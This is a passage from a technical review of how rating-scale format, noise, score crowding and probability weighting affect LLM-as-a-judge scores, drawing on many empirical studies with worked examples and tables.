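Part of each shift may come from the inconsistency between runs that Haldar and Hockenmaier found. This inconsistency depends partly on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay-scoring judges, attributes 38% to 100% of the variance between repeat runs to its sampling temperature of 0.7. Jo and colleagues ran the three open models at 1.0 and the other two at the default settings, and they report no repeat runs on the same scale. Their narrow confidence intervals come from resampling texts, which doesn't remove this noise from the shifts.

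Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows how much a missing baseline can matter. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. An unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the winner, or turned a win into a tie or a tie into a win, on 21.2% of the prompts. When Yorke rewrote the criteria to put accuracy first, 26.9% changed. To separate the two effects, Yorke subtracts the average disagreement of the two setups with themselves. If D is the share of outcomes that differ between two runs, A and B are the setups and A′ and B′ their reruns,

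excess = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A′) + D(B, B′)]

Here the excess is only 6.7 percentage points. The same subtraction would work for the mean shift between two rating scales.

Even without reruns, Jo and colleagues' figures limit how large the noise can be. If a model's answers are independent, scores on two different scales differ on average by at least as much as repeat scores on the same scale, averaged over the two scales. The average difference of 0.068 between decimal scales with different ranges is therefore the most that noise can contribute there, and noise could account for all of it.

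Other experiments show that the numbering of the scale affects scores even after allowing for noise. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 the worst, then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. They also ran the original prompt twice to measure noise. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the two identical runs agreed exactly on 64.3% to 97.7% of scores, even at temperature 0. Reversing the scale lowered agreement below the level between identical runs in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations. In 25 of them, the drop was clearly larger than the 2 percentage points they allowed for noise.

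The baseline, a plain rerun, also changed which judge looked reliable. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 kept almost the same share of their scores when the scale was reversed so that 1 was the best score, 80.8% and 81.9%. But Gemma-4-31B reproduced 97.7% of its scores on a plain rerun and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 4.3 for gpt-5.4. Few people would write a prompt with a reversed scale, so this is a harsher test than switching from 0–10 to 0–20.

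Milder changes to the scale can also affect average scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the numbers on the scale lowered normalised benchmark scores by up to 7.5 points, with the largest drops on a shifted range. Noise is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because averaging over a whole benchmark cancels most random variation.

### Negative numbers and the toxicity scale

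Jo and colleagues' clearest result concerns toxicity. On decimal scales with negative numbers, 47% to 52% of comments fell in the high category, compared with 12% to 22% on decimal scales without them. Noise can't explain this difference, because a rerun would leave the share in each category about the same.

Under the prompt, a comment with no toxicity should get the lowest score, which is −5 on a scale from −5 to +5. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" instead. A comment that is 40% of the way from harmless to extremely toxic should get a 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, which normalises to 0.40. A model that treats 0 as "not toxic" on the signed scale would give it +2, which normalises to 0.70 and puts it in the high category. If t is the toxicity from 0 to 1, this reading changes the normalised score from t to (1 + t)/2, so a comment counts as highly toxic when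 t exceeds one third rather than two thirds.

Survey researchers found a similar effect in people. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reported a survey that asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. The scale had eleven points, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", and ran from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for others. On the 0–10 scale, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% on the signed scale. After conversion to the same range, the average was 6.4 for the 0–10 scale and 7.3 for the signed scale.

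Schwarz and colleagues argue that people read −5 as failure rather than a lack of success. Students showed the same pattern when they rated their parents, which suggests that the survey result isn't just due to reluctance to give oneself a negative number. In another experiment, 22 students read about a person who had rated their satisfaction with their health. They guessed that the person had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month if the rating was −4 on the signed scale, but once if it was the equivalent 1 on the 0–10 scale.

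Negative numbers don't always raise ratings. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, asked 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate the impact of climate change on scales from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". For the impact on people in the world, 82% chose a point below the middle on the scale with negative numbers, compared with 71% on the 0–10 scale. The labels describe two opposite poles, so a negative number is a natural way to express a negative judgement.

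Schwarz and colleagues recommend negative numbers for qualities with two opposite poles and a scale that starts at 0 for qualities that are either absent or present. Jo and colleagues give the same advice for toxicity. Their study only partly supports it, because toxicity was the only quality of the second kind they tested and the tasks also differed in other ways. Still, leaving out negative numbers takes no extra work and avoids the problems they can cause.

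### Comparison with human labels

A stable score can still be wrong, so Jo and colleagues also compared the models' scores with the human labels in their datasets. For sentiment, Spearman's correlation was between 0.87 and 0.95 on every scale, and was lowest (0.87 to 0.90) on three-point whole-number scales. Someone who only needs to rank film reviews can therefore use almost any of these scales.

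For toxicity, the correlations were only 0.24 to 0.38, but the human labels give the share of raters who called a comment toxic, while the models rated how toxic it was. By these labels, 43% of comments fall in the high category, which is closer to the models' results on the signed decimal scales than on the unsigned ones. That is a poor reason to choose a signed scale, because a comment that everyone finds mildly toxic would get the highest label, 1.

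For political leaning, the labels are categories (left, centre and right), so Jo and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the categories and runs from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.58 on three-point whole-number scales to 0.48 on 21-point ones. The three-point scale may have done best because it matches the three labels exactly. Averaged over all scales, macro-F1 was 0.56 with the zero-shot prompt and 0.51 with the rubric. These labels are even harder to interpret, since they describe the outlet that published a sentence. A left-leaning newspaper also prints neutral sentences, and a judge that rates them as neutral is marked wrong.

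### Words, letters and the order of levels

A prompt can name the levels of a scale with words, digits or letters. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, found that models' 1–5 scores agreed better with their 1–10 scores than with their answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Yes/no answers agreed poorly with 1–10 scores on all four criteria they tested. All five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old. The agree/disagree scale also changes more than the labels, because agreeing that an answer is helpful isn't quite the same task as rating how helpful it is.

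Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the descriptions of the five score levels the same but changed how the prompt presented them. The table shows how many of a judge's scores on 2,780 chatbot answers differed from those it gave when the prompt listed the levels as digits from 1 to 5.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
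| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A for the digits | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals for the digits | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| An example answer worth 5 added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Li, Dou and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 0 without a rerun for comparison, so some of these changes are probably noise. The changes also had little effect on agreement with human raters. GPT-4o's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.615 with the original prompt, 0.623 with levels listed from 5 to 1 and 0.606 with letters.

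They nevertheless recommend unconventional formats such as descending order or letters, though the evidence for this is thin. Descending order raised the correlation for Mistral Small from 0.554 to 0.577 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.539 to 0.533 on another. Their advice on example answers is better supported. An example worth full marks consistently gave some of the best agreement with people. When the example was worth 1 to 4 points, several models tended to give other answers similar scores.

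The order of the score levels matters because some judges favour certain positions in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten orders in which each of five levels appears twice in every position. A judge that ignores position would choose each one 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels rather than two or nine.

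Telling the judge to ignore the order hardly helped. Two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging scores from several random orders also worked. For the judges whose agreement with people improved, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain that ten gave. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, changing the order of the criteria also moved the average score for one criterion by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

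### Two prompts for the same summary

The two prompts below apply these findings to rating the accuracy of a news summary. They use the same range and descriptions, so comparing them tests only the format.

| Whole numbers | Decimals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how accurately the summary reports the facts in the article. | The same | With one criterion per prompt, the order of criteria can't affect the score. |
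| Answer with a whole number from 1 to 5. | Answer with a number from 1 to 5, with exactly one decimal place. | Models may ignore mere permission to use decimals. Accuracy needs no negative numbers. |
| 1: no fact is right. 2: most facts are wrong. 3: about half are right. 4: all are right apart from one minor slip. 5: every fact is right. | The same | In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, labels and format changed together on longer scales. |
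| If the summary falls between two descriptions, choose the closer one. | If the summary falls between two descriptions, choose a number between theirs. | Without this line, nothing in the prompt explains what 3.6 means. |
| This summary deserves a 1: […]. This one deserves a 5: […]. | The same, with 1.0 and 5.0 | Examples at both ends reduced position bias, and a lone example with a low score can pull other scores towards it. |
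| List any factual errors briefly, then write the score on a new line. | The same | The form of the answer can change the result by itself. |

The requirement for exactly one decimal place is based on *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), which tested prompts for rating articles from one star to four. One prompt offered "1\* 2\* 3\* or 4\* or a fraction" and never produced a fraction. Prompts that did produce fractions gave 14 to 18 different scores, compared with two or three for whole-number prompts, and the fractions seemed to help rank the articles. Requiring a decimal place doesn't guarantee fractional scores, since the judge can still answer 4.0 every time.

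The last line of the prompts reflects another of Yorke's tests. When the judge gave only a verdict, without reasoning first, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. That prompt also left out other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

Nobody has tested this pair of prompts. Anyone choosing between them can run each one twice on a sample of texts, with the levels in the same order, and apply Yorke's subtraction to the mean shift. Rounding to five points would move evenly spread scores by about 0.06, so only an excess clearly larger than that would suggest that the format changes the judgement as well as the number.

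## Checking which scores the judge uses

Many judges use only a small part of the scale they are given. Counting how often a judge gives each score takes a few minutes and needs no human ratings, so it makes sense to do this before measuring agreement with human raters.

### An early test on a 100-point scale

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100 and plotted 64,000 of the scores. Most were between 70 and 100, with by far the highest peaks at values such as 90 and 95. The models rarely gave a score like 92 and almost never gave one from 1 to 60.

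The same study tested whether finer scales make GPT-4's scores agree more closely with those of expert raters. The experts had rated 16 summaries of each of 100 articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives Kendall's tau between GPT-4's scores and the experts' scores, averaged over the four criteria.

| Scale | Different scores allowed | One answer, temperature 0 | Average of ten answers, temperature 1 |
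|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–5 with the word "weak" or "strong" | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1–5 in thirds (1, 1.33, 1.67 and so on) | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1–10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With single answers, the 1–10 scale did best, and the 1–100 scale did better than 1–5. The number of allowed scores can't be the whole explanation, because the two scales with 13 scores differ by 0.044. The result also depends on the criterion. Among the single-answer scales, 1–100 had the highest tau for coherence (0.463) and the lowest for fluency (0.308).

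Averaging ten answers raised tau on the 1–5 scale by 0.058 and lowered it on the 1–10 scale by 0.039. An average can fall between two whole numbers, so averaging should help a coarse scale most. But the single answers used temperature 0 and the averaged answers used temperature 1, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of temperature. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, where every score was an average of ten answers, raising the temperature steadily lowered agreement unless the model reasoned before scoring. The higher temperature may explain the losses on the finer scales.

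### Why scores crowd together

Stureborg and colleagues suspect that models favour certain scores because of patterns in the human writing they are trained on, but call the mechanism an open question. People favour round numbers, and the paper points out that academic grading also rarely uses marks below 60.

The tendency to choose round numbers is clearer on scales with unusual limits. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 2,284 answers on several scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of them the top score. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5%. Because 7.0 normalises to only 0.80 on that scale, the answers appear worse. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often answered 2.0, but this lowered the normalised scores only slightly because 2.0 normalises to 0.95. Round numbers don't explain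 every result, since the most common score on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 was 4.6.

The other proposed cause is alignment, the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Before this training, the model has only learned to predict the next token in text. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*. The models rated translations, grammatical corrections and the difficulty of words from 0 to 9, and each final score was the average of ten answers.

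To measure crowding, Sato and colleagues used kurtosis. For N scores x with mean x̄ and standard deviation s,

kurtosis = (1/N) Σ ((x − x̄)/s)⁴ − 3

Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and high when most scores lie close together and a few lie far away. The most extreme case was Gemma rating translations from English to German. The kurtosis of its scores rose from 0.27 in the base model to 128 in the tuned one, and their Pearson correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

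Gemma's collapse wasn't typical. Sato and colleagues report 40 comparisons of a base model with its tuned version on translations and grammatical corrections, and the tuned model's scores correlated more strongly with people's in 32 of them. Base models spread their scores more widely, but that isn't evidence of careful judgement. Sato and colleagues suggest that the spread is partly because base models follow instructions poorly and answer almost at random.

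The evidence that alignment causes the crowding is also less consistent than the Gemma example suggests. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammatical corrections but in only 15 of the 28 on translations. It fell in 11 of 14 translation comparisons for Llama and Qwen. Yet the tuned models' plotted scores mostly cluster around 8, even where the human scores are distributed quite differently. Either alignment affects some models much more than others, or kurtosis doesn't fully capture the crowding.

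All four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) cites several studies in which models told to choose numbers at random failed to pick them evenly. The models that failed often included instruction-tuned ones. That fits the alignment explanation, but choosing a random number is a different task from rating a text.

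### Simpler measures than kurtosis

Kurtosis depends heavily on a few scores far from the rest and can miss severe crowding. If a judge gives 99 texts out of 100 the same score and the last a different one, kurtosis is 95. If it gives half the texts one score and half another, kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value, even though the judge still uses only two scores. If it gives every text the same score, the standard deviation is zero and kurtosis is undefined.

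Three other numbers are easier to interpret. The share of texts that get the commonest score shows how far the judge relies on a single answer. The share at the top of the scale shows whether the judge has run out of room to reward better texts. The effective number of points summarises the whole distribution. If pᵢ is the share of texts that get score i,

effective points = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The negated sum is the entropy of the scores. A judge that uses four scores has four effective points if it uses them equally often, and fewer otherwise.

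Suppose a judge on a 0–100 scale gives scores of 80, 85, 90 and 95 to 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% of texts, respectively. Its entropy is 0.32 + 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 1.28, so it has exp(1.28), or about 3.6, effective points. Another judge, on a 1–5 scale, gives scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 5%, 15%, 30%, 35% and 15% of texts, respectively. It has about 4.3 effective points, more than the first judge, whose scale has 101 scores.

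| Measure | 0–100 judge | 1–5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores offered | 101 | 5 |
| Share of the commonest score | 40% | 35% |
| Share at the top of the scale | 0% | 15% |
| Effective points | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Chance that two random texts tie | 30% | 26% |
| Kurtosis | −0.74 | −0.48 |

Kurtosis would make the 0–100 judge's scores look slightly less crowded, but the share of the most common score, the effective number of points and the chance of a tie all show that they are more crowded. The chance of a tie is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. It is the most useful of these measures when a judge is used to pick the better of two texts.

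The two judges' scores keep nearly the same amount of information. If the judges' opinions follow a bell curve, the scores correlate with the unrounded opinions at 0.94 for the 0–100 judge and 0.95 for the 1–5 judge.

Effective points describe only how the scores are distributed. A judge that picked whole-number scores from 0 to 100 at random would have about 101 effective points, but its scores would be useless.

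### Crowding in the models of 2026

Newer models' scores still cluster on a few values. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges rate 15,406 chatbot answers on a 0–100 scale and again on a 1–5 scale. Each judge always gave its most probable score.

| Judge | Different scores used, 0–100 | Multiples of 5, 0–100 | Effective points, 0–100 | Effective points, 1–5 |
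|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 99.6% | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33 | 95.9% | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 33 | 74.7% | 10.6 | 4.3 |

The 0–100 scale offers about twenty times as many scores as the 1–5 scale but yielded only two to three times as many effective points. The extra points still reduced ties when the researchers wanted to pick the best of about four answers to each prompt. Two or more answers tied for the highest score on 77% or 78% of prompts when the judges could only accept or reject an answer, on 60% to 66% with the 1–5 scale, and on 40% to 47% with the 0–100 scale.

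The number of different scores a judge uses depends on how many texts it has rated, because a larger sample contains more of the rare scores. In random samples of a third of this experiment's answers, the number of different scores DeepSeek used fell from 37 to 28 on average, while its effective points hardly changed. Scores that aren't multiples of 5 don't prove finer judgement. Nemotron gave the most of them, yet it agreed least with the reference ratings. Those ratings came from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show which judge people would agree with.

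Decimal scales can have the same problem. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models rate 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The models used between 7 and 28 different scores, and each model's three most common scores covered 81% to 98.5% of its ratings. By entropy, this is equivalent to using only 2.2 to 4.8 scores equally often.

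OLMo-32B, the coarsest of the five, was one of the best at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. Its average score for answers flagged as critical was 2.26 times its average for low-harm answers. For Nemotron-30B, which used 28 different scores, the ratio was 1.69. The critical flag was based on the jury's own median scores, so this isn't a check against medical experts. The ratio is also higher for judges that score harmless answers close to zero. Still, the result suggests that a judge with few effective points can be useful for flagging bad answers.

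Crowding varies greatly between judges. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared judges on solutions to mathematical problems, using a scale from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. All four rated the same solutions, so the difference must come from the judges.

Scores can also cluster in the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale.

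### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a higher temperature, which makes the judge's less probable scores more frequent. Sato and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3 on English-to-German translations and English grammatical corrections. Higher temperatures reduced kurtosis, especially for the models whose scores were most crowded. But agreement with people was best at the models' default temperatures, 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three.

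Recalibration uses human ratings to correct the distribution of the judge's scores. Sato and colleagues estimated how often the judge gives each score overall, p(y), and how often people do, q(y). They then averaged the judge's ten answers for each text, weighting each answer y by q(y)/p(y).

Suppose a judge gives 8 in 70% of its answers and 6 in 10%, while people give 8 to 30% of texts and 6 to 20%. An answer of 8 then has a weight of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and an answer of 6 has a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2. If the judge's ten answers for one text are seven 8s and three 6s, the plain average is 7.4 and the weighted average is 6.7. The rarer answer counts for more because it probably carries more information about the text. But if all ten answers are 8, the weighted average is still 8.

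In the experiment, recalibration lowered kurtosis in six of eight cases but raised the correlation with human scores in only four. The largest gain was from 0.25 to 0.30, for Mistral on grammatical corrections. On the same task, Llama's correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Recalibration also requires human scores for similar texts, and anyone who has those can measure the judge's agreement with people directly.

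Changing the range gave the best results in the study, but no range was best for every model. The table shows the correlations with human ratings of grammatical corrections.

| Tuned model | 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

On translations from English to German, switching the scale from 0–9 to 1–100 raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14 and changed the other three models' correlations by no more than 0.02. The 1–5 scale usually had the lowest kurtosis but not always the highest correlation. Sato and colleagues recommend tuning the range for each task. That is reasonable if the tuning and the final test use different texts. Otherwise, picking the best of three ranges will overstate the benefit, because some of the differences are due to chance.

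Asato and colleagues tried to correct the judge without copying the human distribution. They told the model to pick a random number from the scale and recorded the probability of each number, R(y). An unbiased model would give each number the same probability, U. When the model later rates a text, its original probability p(y) for each score becomes

new p(y) ∝ p(y) · (U / R(y))^λ

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The setting λ controls the strength of the correction, and choosing it requires a small set of human scores. The final score is the average of the possible scores weighted by the new probabilities, and such weighting is a remedy for crowding in its own right.

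For example, a scale from 0 to 5 has six scores, so U is 1/6. Suppose the model picks 5 half the time and 4 one time in six when it should choose at random. With λ set to 1, the correction divides the probability of 5 by three and leaves that of 4 unchanged. If a text's probabilities are 0.6 for 5 and 0.4 for 4, they become 0.33 and 0.67 after normalization, and its weighted score drops from 4.6 to 4.33.

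Asato and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one version, they measured R(y) by simply asking the model for a random number. In another, they put the rating task's instructions before that request. They compared these with contextual calibration, an older method that measures the model's bias toward certain scores by having it rate an empty input such as "N/A". The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human scores.

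| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers with task instructions | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

The version with task instructions improved the average on all four tasks, but the older method did better on two of them. The biggest gain, on sentence similarity, came mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose from 0.75 to 0.78.

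On helpfulness, where the correction failed, most of the judges gave a 3 to the majority of answers on a scale from 0 to 4, although the most common human score was 4. The same models seldom chose 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction treated 3 as underused and made it even more probable. The numbers a model picks most often at random can evidently differ from the scores it overuses as a judge, so the method needs checking on each task.

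Kim and colleagues tested a fix that changes only the prompt, telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. Without this instruction, 64.8% of scores for math problems on the 6.2–7.2 scale differed from the 0–5 scores by more than a tenth of the range. The instruction cut this to 3.2%. For open-ended chat prompts, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is less clear which answers count as excellent. Listing every allowed score in the prompt helped less for both kinds of task.

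This instruction makes crowding at the top worse. With it, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to 95.4% of the mathematical answers. The instruction corrects where scores cluster on the scale, which matters for absolute agreement, but it doesn't help separate good texts from very good ones. Kim and colleagues tried it only on three unusual ranges, but it takes so little effort that it is a sensible first step on any scale. Changing the range is the next easiest option, and it works even with models whose probabilities aren't available.

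### When most texts deserve the same score

If most of the texts are good, the judge's scores should be mostly high. Experts rated most of the summaries used by Stureborg and colleagues 4 or 5 out of 5 for factual consistency. GPT-4, scoring from 1 to 10, often gave much lower scores, and Stureborg and colleagues give this as one reason it agreed poorly with the experts. Spreading GPT-4's scores further would have been a mistake.

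GPT-5-mini may also have been partly right to give the top score 78.9% of the time. Some of the answers were solutions to science and mathematics problems with known results, so Kim and colleagues could check whether the judge separated right from wrong. They used the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. GPT-5-mini reached 0.91, while guessing would give 0.5. Its ratings of open-ended chat answers are harder to trust because it had written the answers itself, and its ratings on the 0–5 scale averaged 97.4 when converted to a 100-point scale.

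Some of the crowding that Sato and colleagues measured may also reflect real similarity in translation quality. For three of their four tuned models, the most common score was slightly more frequent when the source sentence and its translation were predictable to a language model. Predictable sentences may be easier to translate well.

The most direct test is to have people rate a sample of the texts on the same scale and compare the two distributions. If 80% of the human scores are also at the top, the judge's skew is no cause for concern, though the judge may still give its lower scores to the wrong texts. Without human ratings, a second judge can help. If its scores for the same texts are spread across the scale, at least one of the two judges is wrong, as with the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models. Another option is to test the judge on damaged copies of good texts, like those Graham and colleagues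 used to screen crowd workers. A judge that gives full marks to a news summary should lower its score when someone changes a date or deletes half the sentences.

Recalibration is risky when quality varies from one batch of texts to the next. If the human scores come from a mixed batch and the new texts are nearly all good, the correction will give extra weight to the judge's few low answers and will lower scores that were right. If the texts are all good but the differences between them matter, rewriting the descriptions of the scale's points makes more sense. For example, a scale for accurate summaries could start at "every fact is right" and use the higher points for how completely the summary covers the article. That changes what the judge measures, so people would have to rate the texts by the new descriptions as well.

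## Computing fractional scores from token probabilities or repeated answers

Researchers can get fractional scores from a judge that writes only whole numbers by weighting each possible score by its probability and summing the results, or by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. Both methods reduce ties without changing the scale in the prompt.

### The probability-weighted score

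Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed the first method for judges of summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that one digit often dominates a judge's scores, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and that models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. They therefore multiplied each score s on the scale by its probability p(s) and added up the results:

score = Σ p(s) · s

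Suppose a judge rates two news summaries and gives these probabilities to the scores 3, 4 and 5.

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest answer | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second summary | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

The most likely answer is the same for both summaries, so their plain scores tie. The weighted score is higher for the first summary because a 5 was more probable than a 3 for that summary, while a 3 was more probable than a 5 for the second.

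The formula assumes that the probabilities of the scores add up to 1. A judge may also give some probability to other tokens, such as a word that opens a sentence. If those tokens get 20% and the scores split the rest in the same proportions, the sum for the first summary drops from 4.2 to 3.36. Licht and colleagues avoid this by dividing the sum by the total probability of the valid scores.

The average is the best answer for squared error, but not always for absolute error. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is also the best choice for Pearson's correlation. Suppose the probabilities for the first summary are exactly right, so that a human rater would choose 3, 4 or 5 with those chances. The expected squared error is then 0.36 for an answer of 4.2 and 0.40 for an answer of 4, but the expected absolute error is 0.48 for 4.2 and 0.40 for 4. Someone who relies on normalised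 mean absolute error may therefore see a judge get worse with weighting, even though its scores now separate more texts.

Liu and colleagues tested the weighted score on news summaries that experts had rated on four criteria, the same ones Stureborg and colleagues later used. The table gives the average correlations with the experts' ratings.

| Judge | Spearman, unweighted | Spearman, weighted | Kendall, unweighted | Kendall, weighted |
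|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

Weighting raised Spearman's correlation for both judges but lowered Kendall's tau for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to ties in the unweighted scores, which count neither for nor against the judge. This is consistent with how tau-b can score ties higher than guesses. Zhang and colleagues' results show the same pattern for Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained to rate texts. Weighting raised its average Spearman correlation from 0.576 to 0.598 and lowered its tau from 0.493 to 0.478.

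### How much of the gain comes from ties

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two kinds of score on a different task. The judges, GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The study used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which human raters were unanimous. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 9, rated both in one prompt, or named the better one, in each case with and without reasoning first.

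Averaging the judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, beat using its most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. In 40 of these comparisons, the judge rated each answer separately on one scale. The weighted average did better in 33 of those 40 (19 of 20 without reasoning and 14 of 20 with it). The table shows the accuracy of these separate ratings on RewardBench.

| Judge | Likeliest, no reasoning | Weighted, no reasoning | Likeliest, after reasoning | Weighted, after reasoning |
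|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the weighted score's gain in accuracy comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the weighted score ranked the better answer higher 72% and 69% of the time, respectively, while a tie counts as 50%. Breaking the ties adds about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 for Llama, out of total gains of 4.0 and 7.1. On the other pairs, the two kinds of score were about equally accurate.

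A longer scale didn't have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. Rounding the weighted score to a whole number on the nine-point scale worked better, with 85.2% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama. Even someone who needs whole-number scores may therefore do better to compute the weighted score and then round it.

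The experiment tests only the order of two answers. It doesn't show whether weighted scores come closer to human scores as numbers.

### Reasoning before the score

Weighting added 7.4 points on average when the judges answered without reasoning and 2.3 when they reasoned first. The gain was smaller after reasoning because reasoning concentrates the probability on one score. On a range from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 after it. For Llama, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

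The model predicts the score from everything before it, including its own reasoning. Suppose a judge notices the wrong date in a news summary in half of its attempts. If it writes that the date is wrong, a 3 becomes nearly certain. If it overlooks the error, a 5 does. The weighted score is close to a whole number either way, and the probabilities no longer show that the attempt could have gone differently. With y for the score and c for the reasoning, the variance has two parts:

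Var(y) = average of Var(y | c) + variance of E(y | c)

The token probabilities after one piece of reasoning show how uncertain the score is given that reasoning, but not how much the score would vary with different reasoning. Measuring that variation requires sampling several pieces of reasoning, so a judge that reasons before scoring may need both probability weighting and repeated answers.

These results are only weak evidence against reasoning itself. The judges all date from 2024 and wrote only a brief explanation. Leaving it out improved the most likely answer by just 1.4 points on average and made GPT-4o's slightly worse. Reasoning sometimes mattered a great deal when the judges chose the better of two answers. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench with the averaged probabilities fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. A judge checking a summary against a long article probably gains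 more from reasoning than it loses from the narrower spread of its probabilities.

### Ratings, comparisons and fine-tuning on political texts

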